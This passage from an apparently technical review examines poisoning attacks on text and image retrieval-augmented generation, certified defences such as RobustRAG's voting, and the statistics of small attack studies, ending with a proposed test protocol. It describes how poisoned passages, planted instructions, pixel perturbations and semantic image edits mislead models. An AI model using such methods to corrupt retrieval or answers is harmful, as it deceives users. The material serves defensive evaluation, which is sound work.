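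This is a weaker filter than a majority vote. With ten answers the threshold is 2, so two poisoned passages that agree on "red" get the word onto the list. With five or fewer answers the threshold is at most 1, so one poisoned passage is enough. The model then receives both "green" and "red", without their counts, and has to choose between them.

Xiang and colleagues certify an answer by working out every list that an attacker could produce. Suppose nine genuine answers remain, of which eight contain "green", one contains "shingle" and one contains "lake". One poisoned answer brings the total to ten and the threshold to 2. "Green" always stays. "Red" appears in no genuine answer, so its count can't exceed 1 and it is always left out. The attacker can raise "shingle", "lake", both or neither to 2, which gives four possible lists. If the model's answer is correct for all four, the question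 is certified. When the attacker controls more than 15 such words, there are too many lists to check, and the procedure treats the question as not robust.

The other method works while the model is writing. The model uses each passage separately to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the system adds these up across passages. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, $c$ poisoned passages can add at most $c$ to any token's total. If the leading token is far enough ahead, the attacker cannot change it. For long answers, when the lead is too small, the system uses the token the model would have written without retrieval. This method needs access to the model's probabilities, while the keyword method needs only its answers.

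### What RobustRAG achieved

The tests used 100 questions per dataset, or 50 for biographies, and ten passages from Google Search for each question. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023. Certified scores assume one poisoned passage among the ten.

| Task and method | No defence, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, vote | 79.0 | 78.0 | 69.0 |
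| RealtimeQA, keywords | 61.0 | 64.0 | 34.0 |
| RealtimeQA, token probabilities | 61.0 | 61.0 | 31.0 |
| Natural Questions, keywords | 57.0 | 56.0 | 31.0 |
| Natural Questions, token probabilities | 57.0 | 53.0 | 36.0 |
| Biographies, keywords | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |
| Biographies, token probabilities | 71.8 | 62.4 | 41.6 |

The defence reduced accuracy only slightly on clean questions with short answers, but by about nine points on biographies. A different setting raised the clean biography score to 70.6. Its certified score of 38.8 is only an estimate, because Xiang and colleagues checked a random sample of the possible outputs when there were too many to check them all. The vote certified 88% of the accuracy it had without an attack, while the keyword method certified only about half on RealtimeQA, where the attacker has many more ways to influence a written answer.

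RobustRAG also kept the benefit of retrieval. Without any passages, Llama-2 answered 2% of the RealtimeQA short-answer questions correctly. TextTrust and Field-Selector, which Eletter and colleagues tested on QIMG-7, fall back on the model's memory when they treat the evidence as unreliable, which would be almost useless on these questions.

Xiang and colleagues also ran two actual attacks. On RealtimeQA, planted instructions made the undefended Llama-2 give the attacker's answer 97% of the time, and PoisonedRAG did so 76% of the time. With the keyword method, these rates fell to 12% and 11%, and accuracy stayed at 64% under both attacks.

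Those measurements give an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, because a better attack might reduce accuracy further, and the certificate gives a lower limit. On these 100 questions, accuracy against the most damaging possible passage must therefore be between 34% and 64%. Testing with a dataset of attacks can reduce the upper limit but can't establish the lower one. The lower limit holds even against an attacker who knows the defence completely, so researchers don't need to build an adaptive attack to check it.

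The certificate still depends on data in other ways. Xiang and colleagues need a set of questions with correct answers and clean search results to calculate it, and they would have to repeat the calculation for a new model. Ordinary tests are needed to measure how accurate the defended system is without an attack. They are also needed to measure how many poisoned entries usually reach the top ten, since a guarantee against one is of little use if attackers regularly get three in.

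With Mistral-7B, RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG, even though it made ten calls, because each call processed one passage instead of ten. Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) argue in *RAGPart & RAGMask* that separate calls are typically infeasible where time and cost matter. Given the measured times, that seems too strong for short passages. The objection may be stronger for images, since every call would repeat the user's photograph as well as the instructions.

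### Where the guarantee ends

Pathmanathan and colleagues' other, more serious objection is that each genuine passage has to answer the question by itself, and the retriever has to return enough such passages to outnumber the poisoned ones. Google Search often finds several pages that give the same fact, but a museum may own only one photograph of the boathouse.

Under the counting rule, if $c$ of the $k$ retrieved entries are poisoned, the other $k-c$ must win by more than $c$, which is impossible unless $k$ exceeds $2c$. Protection against a single poisoned entry therefore requires at least three entries, and with exactly three, both genuine ones must agree. The system attacked in *MM-PoisonRAG* gives its generator only one or two images, so this method could not guarantee protection there. The method also offers no guarantee when the attacker fills every retrieved place, as in *FAIRP*,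 although reading the entries separately might make the system answer "I don't know" instead of guessing from a picture of a cyclist.

Reading retrieved items separately can even remove some protection. When Liang and colleagues placed two ordinary photographs beside the false one, the attack succeeded slightly less often. If the generator read each picture alone, it should reply "I don't know" to those two. The only answer would then come from the false picture, and a lone answer always passes RobustRAG's keyword rule, so the small benefit would probably disappear.

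Questions that need several items are also a problem. If a visitor asks which of two carvings is better preserved, no single photograph contains the answer, and every separate call should return "I don't know". RobustRAG can instead process passages in small groups, but this helps only if the right two end up together, which has a one in nine chance if ten photographs are paired at random. Larger groups also weaken the guarantee, because ten entries in groups of three give only four answers, and one poisoned entry compromises its whole group. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage can answer, and suggest splitting harder ones into simpler parts. For the carvings, the system could answer a question about the condition of each and then compare the answers, though it would need several photographs of each carving to outvote a false one.

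The method may be better suited to medical systems that retrieve similar patients' cases. Several genuine reports can each support the same diagnosis, so a single report altered by M3Att would be outnumbered.

### What changes when the entries are images

The counting argument holds whatever a poisoned entry contains, so a system that queries a vision-language model about each image separately could use the same vote. The guarantee would then cover pixel perturbations of any size, false captions and semantic edits.

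The guarantee would not cover the user's own photograph. The generator receives that photograph in every separate call, so a perturbation like the one in HV-Attack could corrupt all ten answers. It could also make the search return other entries in place of all ten genuine ones.

Certificates for altered inputs work differently. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) certifies a filter that labels image-text pairs as safe or unsafe. Randomised smoothing adds noise to many copies of an input and takes the most common label. A small change to the input can shift each label's frequency only by a limited amount, so it cannot change the result if the most common label has a large enough lead. The certificate covers image changes up to a size $\epsilon$ together with text changes up to a size $d$. The method suits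 a choice between two labels better than a free-text answer, and repainting a roof would usually exceed $\epsilon$.

### Guarantees with weaker foundations

A proof is only as useful as its assumptions. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, present RAGuard, which retrieves extra texts and filters out those that look unnatural or match the question suspiciously well. Their theorem gives a minimum accuracy for $k$ retrieved texts:

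$$\text{accuracy}\ge1-e^{-\gamma k},\qquad \gamma=\tfrac13\left(\tfrac12-x\right)^2x$$

Here $x$ is the share of poisoned texts in the knowledge base multiplied by the chance that one passes the filters. The largest possible value of $\gamma$ is 1/162, at $x=1/6$, so with ten texts the theorem never guarantees more than 6% accuracy. As the filters approach perfection, $x$ and the guaranteed accuracy both approach zero. The theorem also assumes that the model answers correctly whenever most of the texts are genuine, which an attack with one persuasive entry is designed to prevent. RobustRAG avoids that assumption by separating the passages. RAGuard's filters may still work well in practice, but this theorem doesn't show that they do.

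*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) also offers provable guarantees for text and gives more weight to documents that seem more reliable. Xiang and colleagues ignore signals such as search rank and date because an attacker can manipulate them. A museum's own record of who uploaded a photograph would be harder to fake, so weighting by source could be worthwhile in a collection with controlled access. In *PRA-RAG* (2026), Tan, Zheng and colleagues propose another method of combining retrieved texts that has provable guarantees, and point out that existing defences become unreliable when the model knows little about the subject.

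### Other defences built for images

The trained retriever in *DSPrompt* has the strongest measured results among the defences designed for image retrieval, and it stopped most of PoisonedEye's class attacks. It offers no certificate, but it reduces the number of poisoned entries that reach the generator. It could therefore complement a vote, which works only when that number is small.

*FAIRP* tested a defence that combines the rankings from four searches, each using a different wording of the question. An entry gets $1/(60+r)$ points for every search in which it ranks $r$-th, counting only the top ten. A genuine entry that ranks fourth in every search scores $4/64\approx0.063$, which beats the $1/61\approx0.016$ of a poisoned image that ranks first in one search and misses the top ten in the others. Merging the searches weakened the attack but did not stop it, possibly because all four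 use the same photograph. A poisoned image that closely matches the photograph can rank first in every search and score $4/61\approx0.066$.

*VaccineRAG* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains multimodal models to write an analysis of each retrieved sample before answering. This resembles separate reading, but the model writes all the analyses in one output, so a poisoned image could still affect what it writes about the others. The counting argument would then not apply.

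## What small, separately built tests can show about robustness

Most multimodal systems have no certificate like RobustRAG's, which limits what any attacker can do, so the evidence about their robustness comes from experiments. Each team chose its own questions, models and definition of success, and some samples are very small. The published counts are detailed enough for readers to calculate how much uncertainty this leaves.

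### How precise the rates are

An attack success rate is an estimate from a sample. The Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that fit the observed count reasonably well, and it remains usable for small samples. For a success share $\hat p$ in $n$ independent attempts, the 95% interval, with $z=1.96$, is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

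| Result | Successes | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Pic, altered page first, ColPali | 3 of 5 | 60% | 23–88% |
| One Pic, altered page first, CLIP-L | 5 of 5 | 100% | 57–100% |
| FAIRP, Qwen2.5-VL with CLIP | 24 of 35 | 69% | 52–81% |
| Poisoned-MRAG, best InfoSeek result | 49 of 50 | 98% | 90–100% |
| MM-PoisonRAG, local attack, MultimodalQA | 71 of 125 | 57% | 48–65% |
| FAIRP, LLaVA-1.6 with UniIR | 236 of 252 | 94% | 90–96% |

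The intervals for ColPali and CLIP-L overlap widely. Given eight successes in ten runs, an attack equally effective against both retrievers would succeed in all five CLIP-L runs 22% of the time, so the single-question test cannot show that ColPali is harder to attack. The universal attack test can show this, because the altered page ranked first for more than 90% of questions with CLIP-L and for none with ColPali. Twenty test questions are enough to establish a difference that large.

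Small tests cannot establish that an attack never works. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of no success in $n$ independent questions is $(1-p)^n$. For $n=20$, this chance is still 5% when $p$ is about 14%, so 20 failures in a row are compatible with an attack that works on one question in seven. Ruling out a success rate of 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 questions without a success, and ruling out 1% takes 299.

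### Repeated attempts on the same questions

These calculations assume that the attempts are independent, but many are not. In the single-question test, Shereen and colleagues ran all five attacks on the same question, starting from different pages. The interval of 23–88% therefore describes how much the result depends on the starting page, but not how much it would vary across the questions users might ask.

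Their universal test has a milder form of the problem. Five altered pages and 20 test questions give 100 attempts per combination of models. If all 100 were independent, zero successes would put the upper limit on the true success rate at 3% instead of 14%. But every page is tested with the same 20 questions, so the proper limit is between the two.

A standard correction estimates how many independent observations a clustered sample is worth. With $N$ results in groups of $m$, and a correlation of $\rho$ between results in the same group,

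$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

QIMG-7 has 1,760 rows, but they come from 110 questions with 16 rows each. If the correlation between rows from the same question is $\rho=0.5$, they carry about as much information as 207 independent rows, and at $\rho=1$ only as much as 110. Eletter and colleagues correctly account for this by resampling whole questions, with all their rows, when they calculate confidence intervals. However, they keep the generated answers and the judge's scores fixed, so the intervals leave out variation between runs of the same models.

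The category-wide test in *FAIRP* has 740 questions in 25 categories, and every question in a category is tested with the same three images, made for that category. If results within a category had a correlation of even 0.1, the 740 questions would be equivalent to about 190 independent ones.

Reusing questions causes a different problem in the test of *MM-PoisonRAG*'s global attack. The attacker optimises the image on every question in the task, and the test uses the same questions, so the 0% accuracy applies to an attacker who knows all the questions in advance. The attack might well work on new questions, since the universal page in the One Pic study remained effective on unseen questions with CLIP-L, but this test does not measure that.

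### What counts as an attempt

Vis-Poison's success rates of 40–65% include only pictures that passed the verifier. The attacker tried 6,046 questions and obtained 4,416 usable pictures, or 73%. Counting the other questions as failures gives

$$0.730\times40.16\%\approx29\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.730\times65.40\%\approx48\%$$

This correction is somewhat too severe. Liang and colleagues allowed just one round of editing, and an attacker who let the planner revise its failures would probably rescue some of them. In the smaller trial of 180 attempts, about 20% of the rejected pictures also seem to have misled GPT-5.4, compared with 74% of the accepted ones. If that ratio holds generally, an attacker who planted the rejects as well would succeed on about 32–52% of questions. On the other hand, Liang and colleagues arrived at the 6,046 candidates after removing questions that need several images,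 ambiguous questions, and those on which two screening models disagreed.

*FAIRP* counts only questions that the generator got wrong without retrieval and right with it, which isolates the benefit of retrieval but leaves few questions. Across the 24 combinations of retriever, generator and marking method in the fixed-question setting, 3,367 of 24,000 results (14%) were eligible. The average attack success rate was 77.6%, but the 2,667 successful attacks made up about 11% of all results.

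Average accuracy fell by 13.2 points, slightly more than 11, because the attack also made the generator miss some questions it had answered correctly without retrieval. With Qwen2.5-VL and CLIP, under the string-matching rule, accuracy dropped from 23.1% to 15.5%, a net loss of 76 questions out of 1,000. Only 35 questions were eligible for the success rate, so it leaves out at least 41 of the lost answers. The average fall of 13.2 points was 43% of the starting accuracy of 30.4%. To see all these effects, a reader needs the success rate and the accuracy before and after the attack.

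*MM-PoisonRAG* also filters its questions, keeping only those that LLaVA and Qwen-VL-Chat both answer wrongly without retrieval. This leaves 125 of 229 in MultimodalQA. The 71 successful attacks are 57% of the questions kept and 31% of the original set. The rate for the full set could be anywhere from 31% to 76%, because the other 104 questions were not attacked. In Vis-Poison, attacks succeeded about 15 percentage points less often when the model already knew the answer. If the same were true here, the rate for all 229 questions would be about 50%.

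### Wrong answers that the attack did not cause

A generator can give the attacker's chosen answer by chance. The results of *MM-PoisonRAG* allow a rough estimate of how often this happens, because retriever access changes how often the poisoned entry reaches the generator. Let $h$ be the share of questions for which it does, $b$ the rate at which the attacker's answer appears anyway, and $e$ the increase when the generator sees the poisoned entry. The measured success rate is then

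$$s=b+h\,e$$

| Question set, LLaVA, no reranking | Poisoned entry retrieved, without and with retriever access | Attacker's answer given, without and with retriever access | Estimated $b$ | Estimated $e$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultimodalQA | 36.0%, 88.8% | 22.4%, 56.8% | about 0% | 65 points |
| WebQA | 58.1%, 99.8% | 19.4%, 23.0% | 14% | 9 points |

On MultimodalQA, the poisoned entry seems to account for essentially all the successes. On WebQA, more than half of the reported 23% might have occurred without it. Scoring may explain the difference, since MultimodalQA requires an exact match while WebQA gives credit for overlapping key terms. The estimate assumes that the pixel changes do not make the false picture less convincing. If they do, the estimated $b$ is too high. Counting how often the attacker's answer appears with a clean knowledge base would measure $b$ directly.

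### Headline rates that cannot be compared

| Attack and rate | What counts as success | Entries read / planted | Knowledge base | Access needed | Generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-PoisonRAG, local, 56.8% | Attacker's answer | 1 / 1 | The questions' own supporting entries | Retriever | From 2023 |
| One Pic, one question, 40–100% | Altered page ranked first | 1 / 1 | 1,000 pages | Retriever and generator | Small, 2024–2025 |
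| M3Att, 32.6% | Poisoned entry ranked first | 1 / 40 for all queries | More than 4,000 X-rays | Retriever | None involved |
| FAIRP, fixed question, 77.6% | Right answer turned wrong | 3 / 3 | 481,782 entries | Retriever and captioning model | 2024–2025 |
| Vis-Poison, 40–65% | Attacker's answer | 1 / 1 | 30,000 images | None | 2025–2026 |

FAIRP looks stronger than Vis-Poison by these rates, but weaker when the rates are calculated over all the questions asked, at about 11% compared with 29–48% for Vis-Poison. That second comparison is unfair to FAIRP, because its attacker had to outrank entries in a collection 16 times as large and its generators answered few questions correctly even before the attack.

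Similar rates can also come from very different tests. The local attack in *MM-PoisonRAG* reached 46.4% without any access to the system, close to the lower end of Vis-Poison's range. But it targeted models from 2023 and a knowledge base built from the test questions' supporting entries. MultimodalQA supplies one such entry per question, so the knowledge base probably held a few hundred entries. Vis-Poison's pictures competed with 30,000 others and misled models from 2026.

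Poisoned-MRAG and FAIRP come closest to a fair comparison, because both report results on the same 481,782 entries and let the generator read three retrieved items. But Poisoned-MRAG planted five entries per question, with text the attacker chose, and counted an attack as successful only if the generator gave the attacker's chosen answer. FAIRP planted three images without text and counted any wrong answer. The difference between their success rates, 98% and 77.6%, cannot be traced to any one of these choices.

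Even within a study, the best results often come from different systems. In *MM-PoisonRAG*, the attacker's best result without access to the retriever was 46.4%, against Qwen-VL-Chat with reranking, and the best with access was 56.8%, against LLaVA without reranking. The difference of 13 out of 125 questions therefore can't be attributed to access alone. In matched systems, access gained the attacker between 0 and 43 questions. It helped most when there was no reranker, probably because a reranker relies less on the similarity score that the pixel changes had raised.

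Zhang and colleagues built a common question set for their text benchmark, RSB, because studies with different questions are difficult to compare. Studies also need to use the same knowledge base to be comparable. In their tests, adding correct texts to the knowledge base cut the attack's success rate from 62% to 3%, even though the attack and the questions stayed the same.

### Why pictures mattered so little in QIMG-7 and so much in Vis-Poison

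On QIMG-7, corrupting the picture did not lower the average score when the text was true. In Vis-Poison, generators shown a false picture gave the attacker's answer 69.8% of the time, so at most 30.2% of their answers could have been right. With the genuine picture, 83.6% were right, so the false picture lowered accuracy by at least 53 points.

These results are compatible, because the generators received different evidence for different kinds of question. A simple measure of how much a question depends on its picture is the gain from adding a genuine one:

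| | Score without a picture | Score with a genuine picture | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| QIMG-7, with five true passages | 92.0 | 90.4 | −1.6 points |
| Vis-Poison, no text | 49.3 | 83.6 | +34.3 points |

QIMG-7's passages already answer its questions, so corrupting the picture removes nothing needed to answer them, and true passages can contradict a false picture. In Vis-Poison, the generator has only the picture. The verifier also confirmed that each Vis-Poison picture supports the attacker's answer, while some of QIMG-7's corrupted pictures contain no false fact.

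Eletter and colleagues limit their conclusion to questions that depend mainly on text, which seems right. A direct check would combine the designs by asking the downspout question with the false picture, both with and without a true passage that mentions red downspouts. If the explanation above is correct, the passage should remove much of the picture's effect.

### Stored attacks and adaptive attacks

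Like the One Pic pages, stored *FAIRP* images could make a new retriever look robust when it is not. Their transfer rate is 3%, so a developer testing with them would measure an attack success rate of at most 3%, because an attack counts as a success only if the retriever returns a poisoned entry. Images computed for the new retriever might succeed as often as the originals did, which was 68–89% of the time, depending on the retriever.

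Researchers studying image classifiers have already learned to distrust such results. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven worked by making gradients hard to use. Attacks designed for those seven broke six completely and one partly. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences. The gaps described earlier between stored and adaptive attacks, for text-based agents and for the InternVL3 judge in the One Pic study, fit the same pattern.

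Adaptive attacks matter when a defence appears to work against ordinary ones. Most of the filters in the Vis-Poison and MM-PoisonRAG experiments failed against ordinary attacks, so adaptive ones were unnecessary. In RSB, TrustRAG cut PoisonedRAG's success from 62% to 5%, but the attack was the same kind that the undefended system faced, so the 5% is best read as a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve.

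The choice of attacks in a fixed set can matter as much as their age. RSB's tests on Natural Questions include thirteen attacks against AstuteRAG, a defence that changes how the system prompts the model and uses the retrieved text. The six attacks that aim at a refusal each succeeded at most 8% of the time, while the seven that aim at a chosen false answer succeeded 33–69% of the time. The average success rate over all thirteen attacks is almost the same against AstuteRAG (29%) and RobustRAG (27%), but the highest is 69% against AstuteRAG and 53% against RobustRAG. The highest rate is more useful than the average because an attacker can choose the method.

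Semantic edits carry over to newer retrievers better than pixel perturbations do, and Liang and colleagues' comparison of 180 edited pictures with their originals helps to explain why. The cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between the edited picture and its original was below 0.2 for 98.9% of the pairs in the shared-space system and 88.3% in the caption-based system. The edited picture therefore keeps most of the original's relevance, and a newer retriever that finds the original should usually find the edited version too.

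Stored edits can still make a forgery detector look better than it is. One image editor, FLUX.2, made all 4,416 pictures, so a developer could train a detector to recognise that editor's output and report an excellent result. The detector that Nguyen and colleagues trained on another editor's pictures had this weakness. Tests therefore need new edits from an editor that the developer did not use.

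### One success can prove a weakness

A security researcher could object that much of this is irrelevant, because one clear success proves that an attack is possible. The One Pic study did not need 300 questions to prove that an attacker can get a false page to the top of ColPali's results.

That is correct, and it follows from the form of the two claims. A weakness exists if *some* permitted attack works. A system is robust only if *every* permitted attack fails. If $A$ is the set of permitted attacks and $T$ the few that somebody tried, then

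$$\min_{a\in A}\text{accuracy}(a)\;\le\;\min_{a\in T}\text{accuracy}(a)$$

Trying more attacks can only lower the right-hand side. Small studies are therefore much better at exposing weaknesses than at establishing robustness, and the attack papers are valuable for exposing them. Waiting for a large benchmark before fixing a demonstrated flaw would be a mistake.

The argument has limits even for attacks. The attack has to have caused the attacker's chosen answer, and on WebQA some of those answers may have appeared by chance. A successful attack also proves a weakness only to attackers with the same access, so a page computed using both models does not show that an outsider could attack a system whose models are secret.

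A single success also leaves the size of the problem unknown, and an operator has to choose between defences on that basis. Suppose one defence lets 40% of attacks through and another 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, with separate questions for each defence, a tester needs

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.4\times0.6+0.3\times0.7)}{(0.4-0.3)^2}\approx353$$

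questions per defence. Testing both on the same questions usually takes fewer. *MM-PoisonRAG*'s 125 MultimodalQA questions and RSB's 100 per attack category are too few to separate defences this close together, unless pairing helps a great deal.

### A minimum adequate test

These problems suggest that a minimal test of, say, the museum's photograph assistant would need about 350 independent questions, each with its own target answer. A tester would proceed as follows.

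1. Collect paired evidence. Each question needs a genuine entry, a false version of it, and another genuine entry about the same subject. Run the question without retrieval, with the clean collection, and with the false entry added. Then give the generator the genuine and false entries together, to see which it follows when retrieval is not the obstacle.
2. Search a collection at least as large as the real one, with many photographs of similar subjects. Size alone can change the result considerably. If CLIP's rate of returning Vis-Poison's false pictures kept falling with each tripling as it did between 10,000 and 30,000 images, it would drop from 67% to about 45% at 600,000 images. The newest retriever would be at about 72%.
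3. Regenerate the attacks against the complete system, including its defence. Use at least false text, a semantic edit and a pixel perturbation, and have somebody who understands the defence design an attack specifically for it. Count a question as safe only if the system withstands every attack.
4. Hold questions back. An attack that covers many questions should be optimised on one group and tested on another, with different user photographs where the system accepts them. The developer should also choose the defence's settings on questions that the final test does not use.
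5. Publish every count: questions attempted, failed forgeries, poisoned entries retrieved, attacker's answers with and without the attack, and correct answers before and after it. Include the correct answers that the defence blocked when nobody was attacking.

Repeated runs from different starting images are still worthwhile, but they belong inside a question when the tester calculates the interval.

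The pixel attack is likely to be among the more time-consuming parts, but it is feasible. Zhuang and colleagues needed 20 minutes per page for ColPali. At that rate, 350 questions would take about 117 hours on one H100 processor for each system tested, compared with roughly 325 hours for all the experiments in the One Pic study. Checking the forgeries by hand, at two minutes each, would add about 12 hours per set.

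If no attack succeeded on any of the 350 questions, the tester could say with 95% confidence that these attacks work on fewer than 0.9% of similar questions. That figure would apply only to the attacks tried, so a new retriever, a new defence or a better attack would be a reason to repeat the test.
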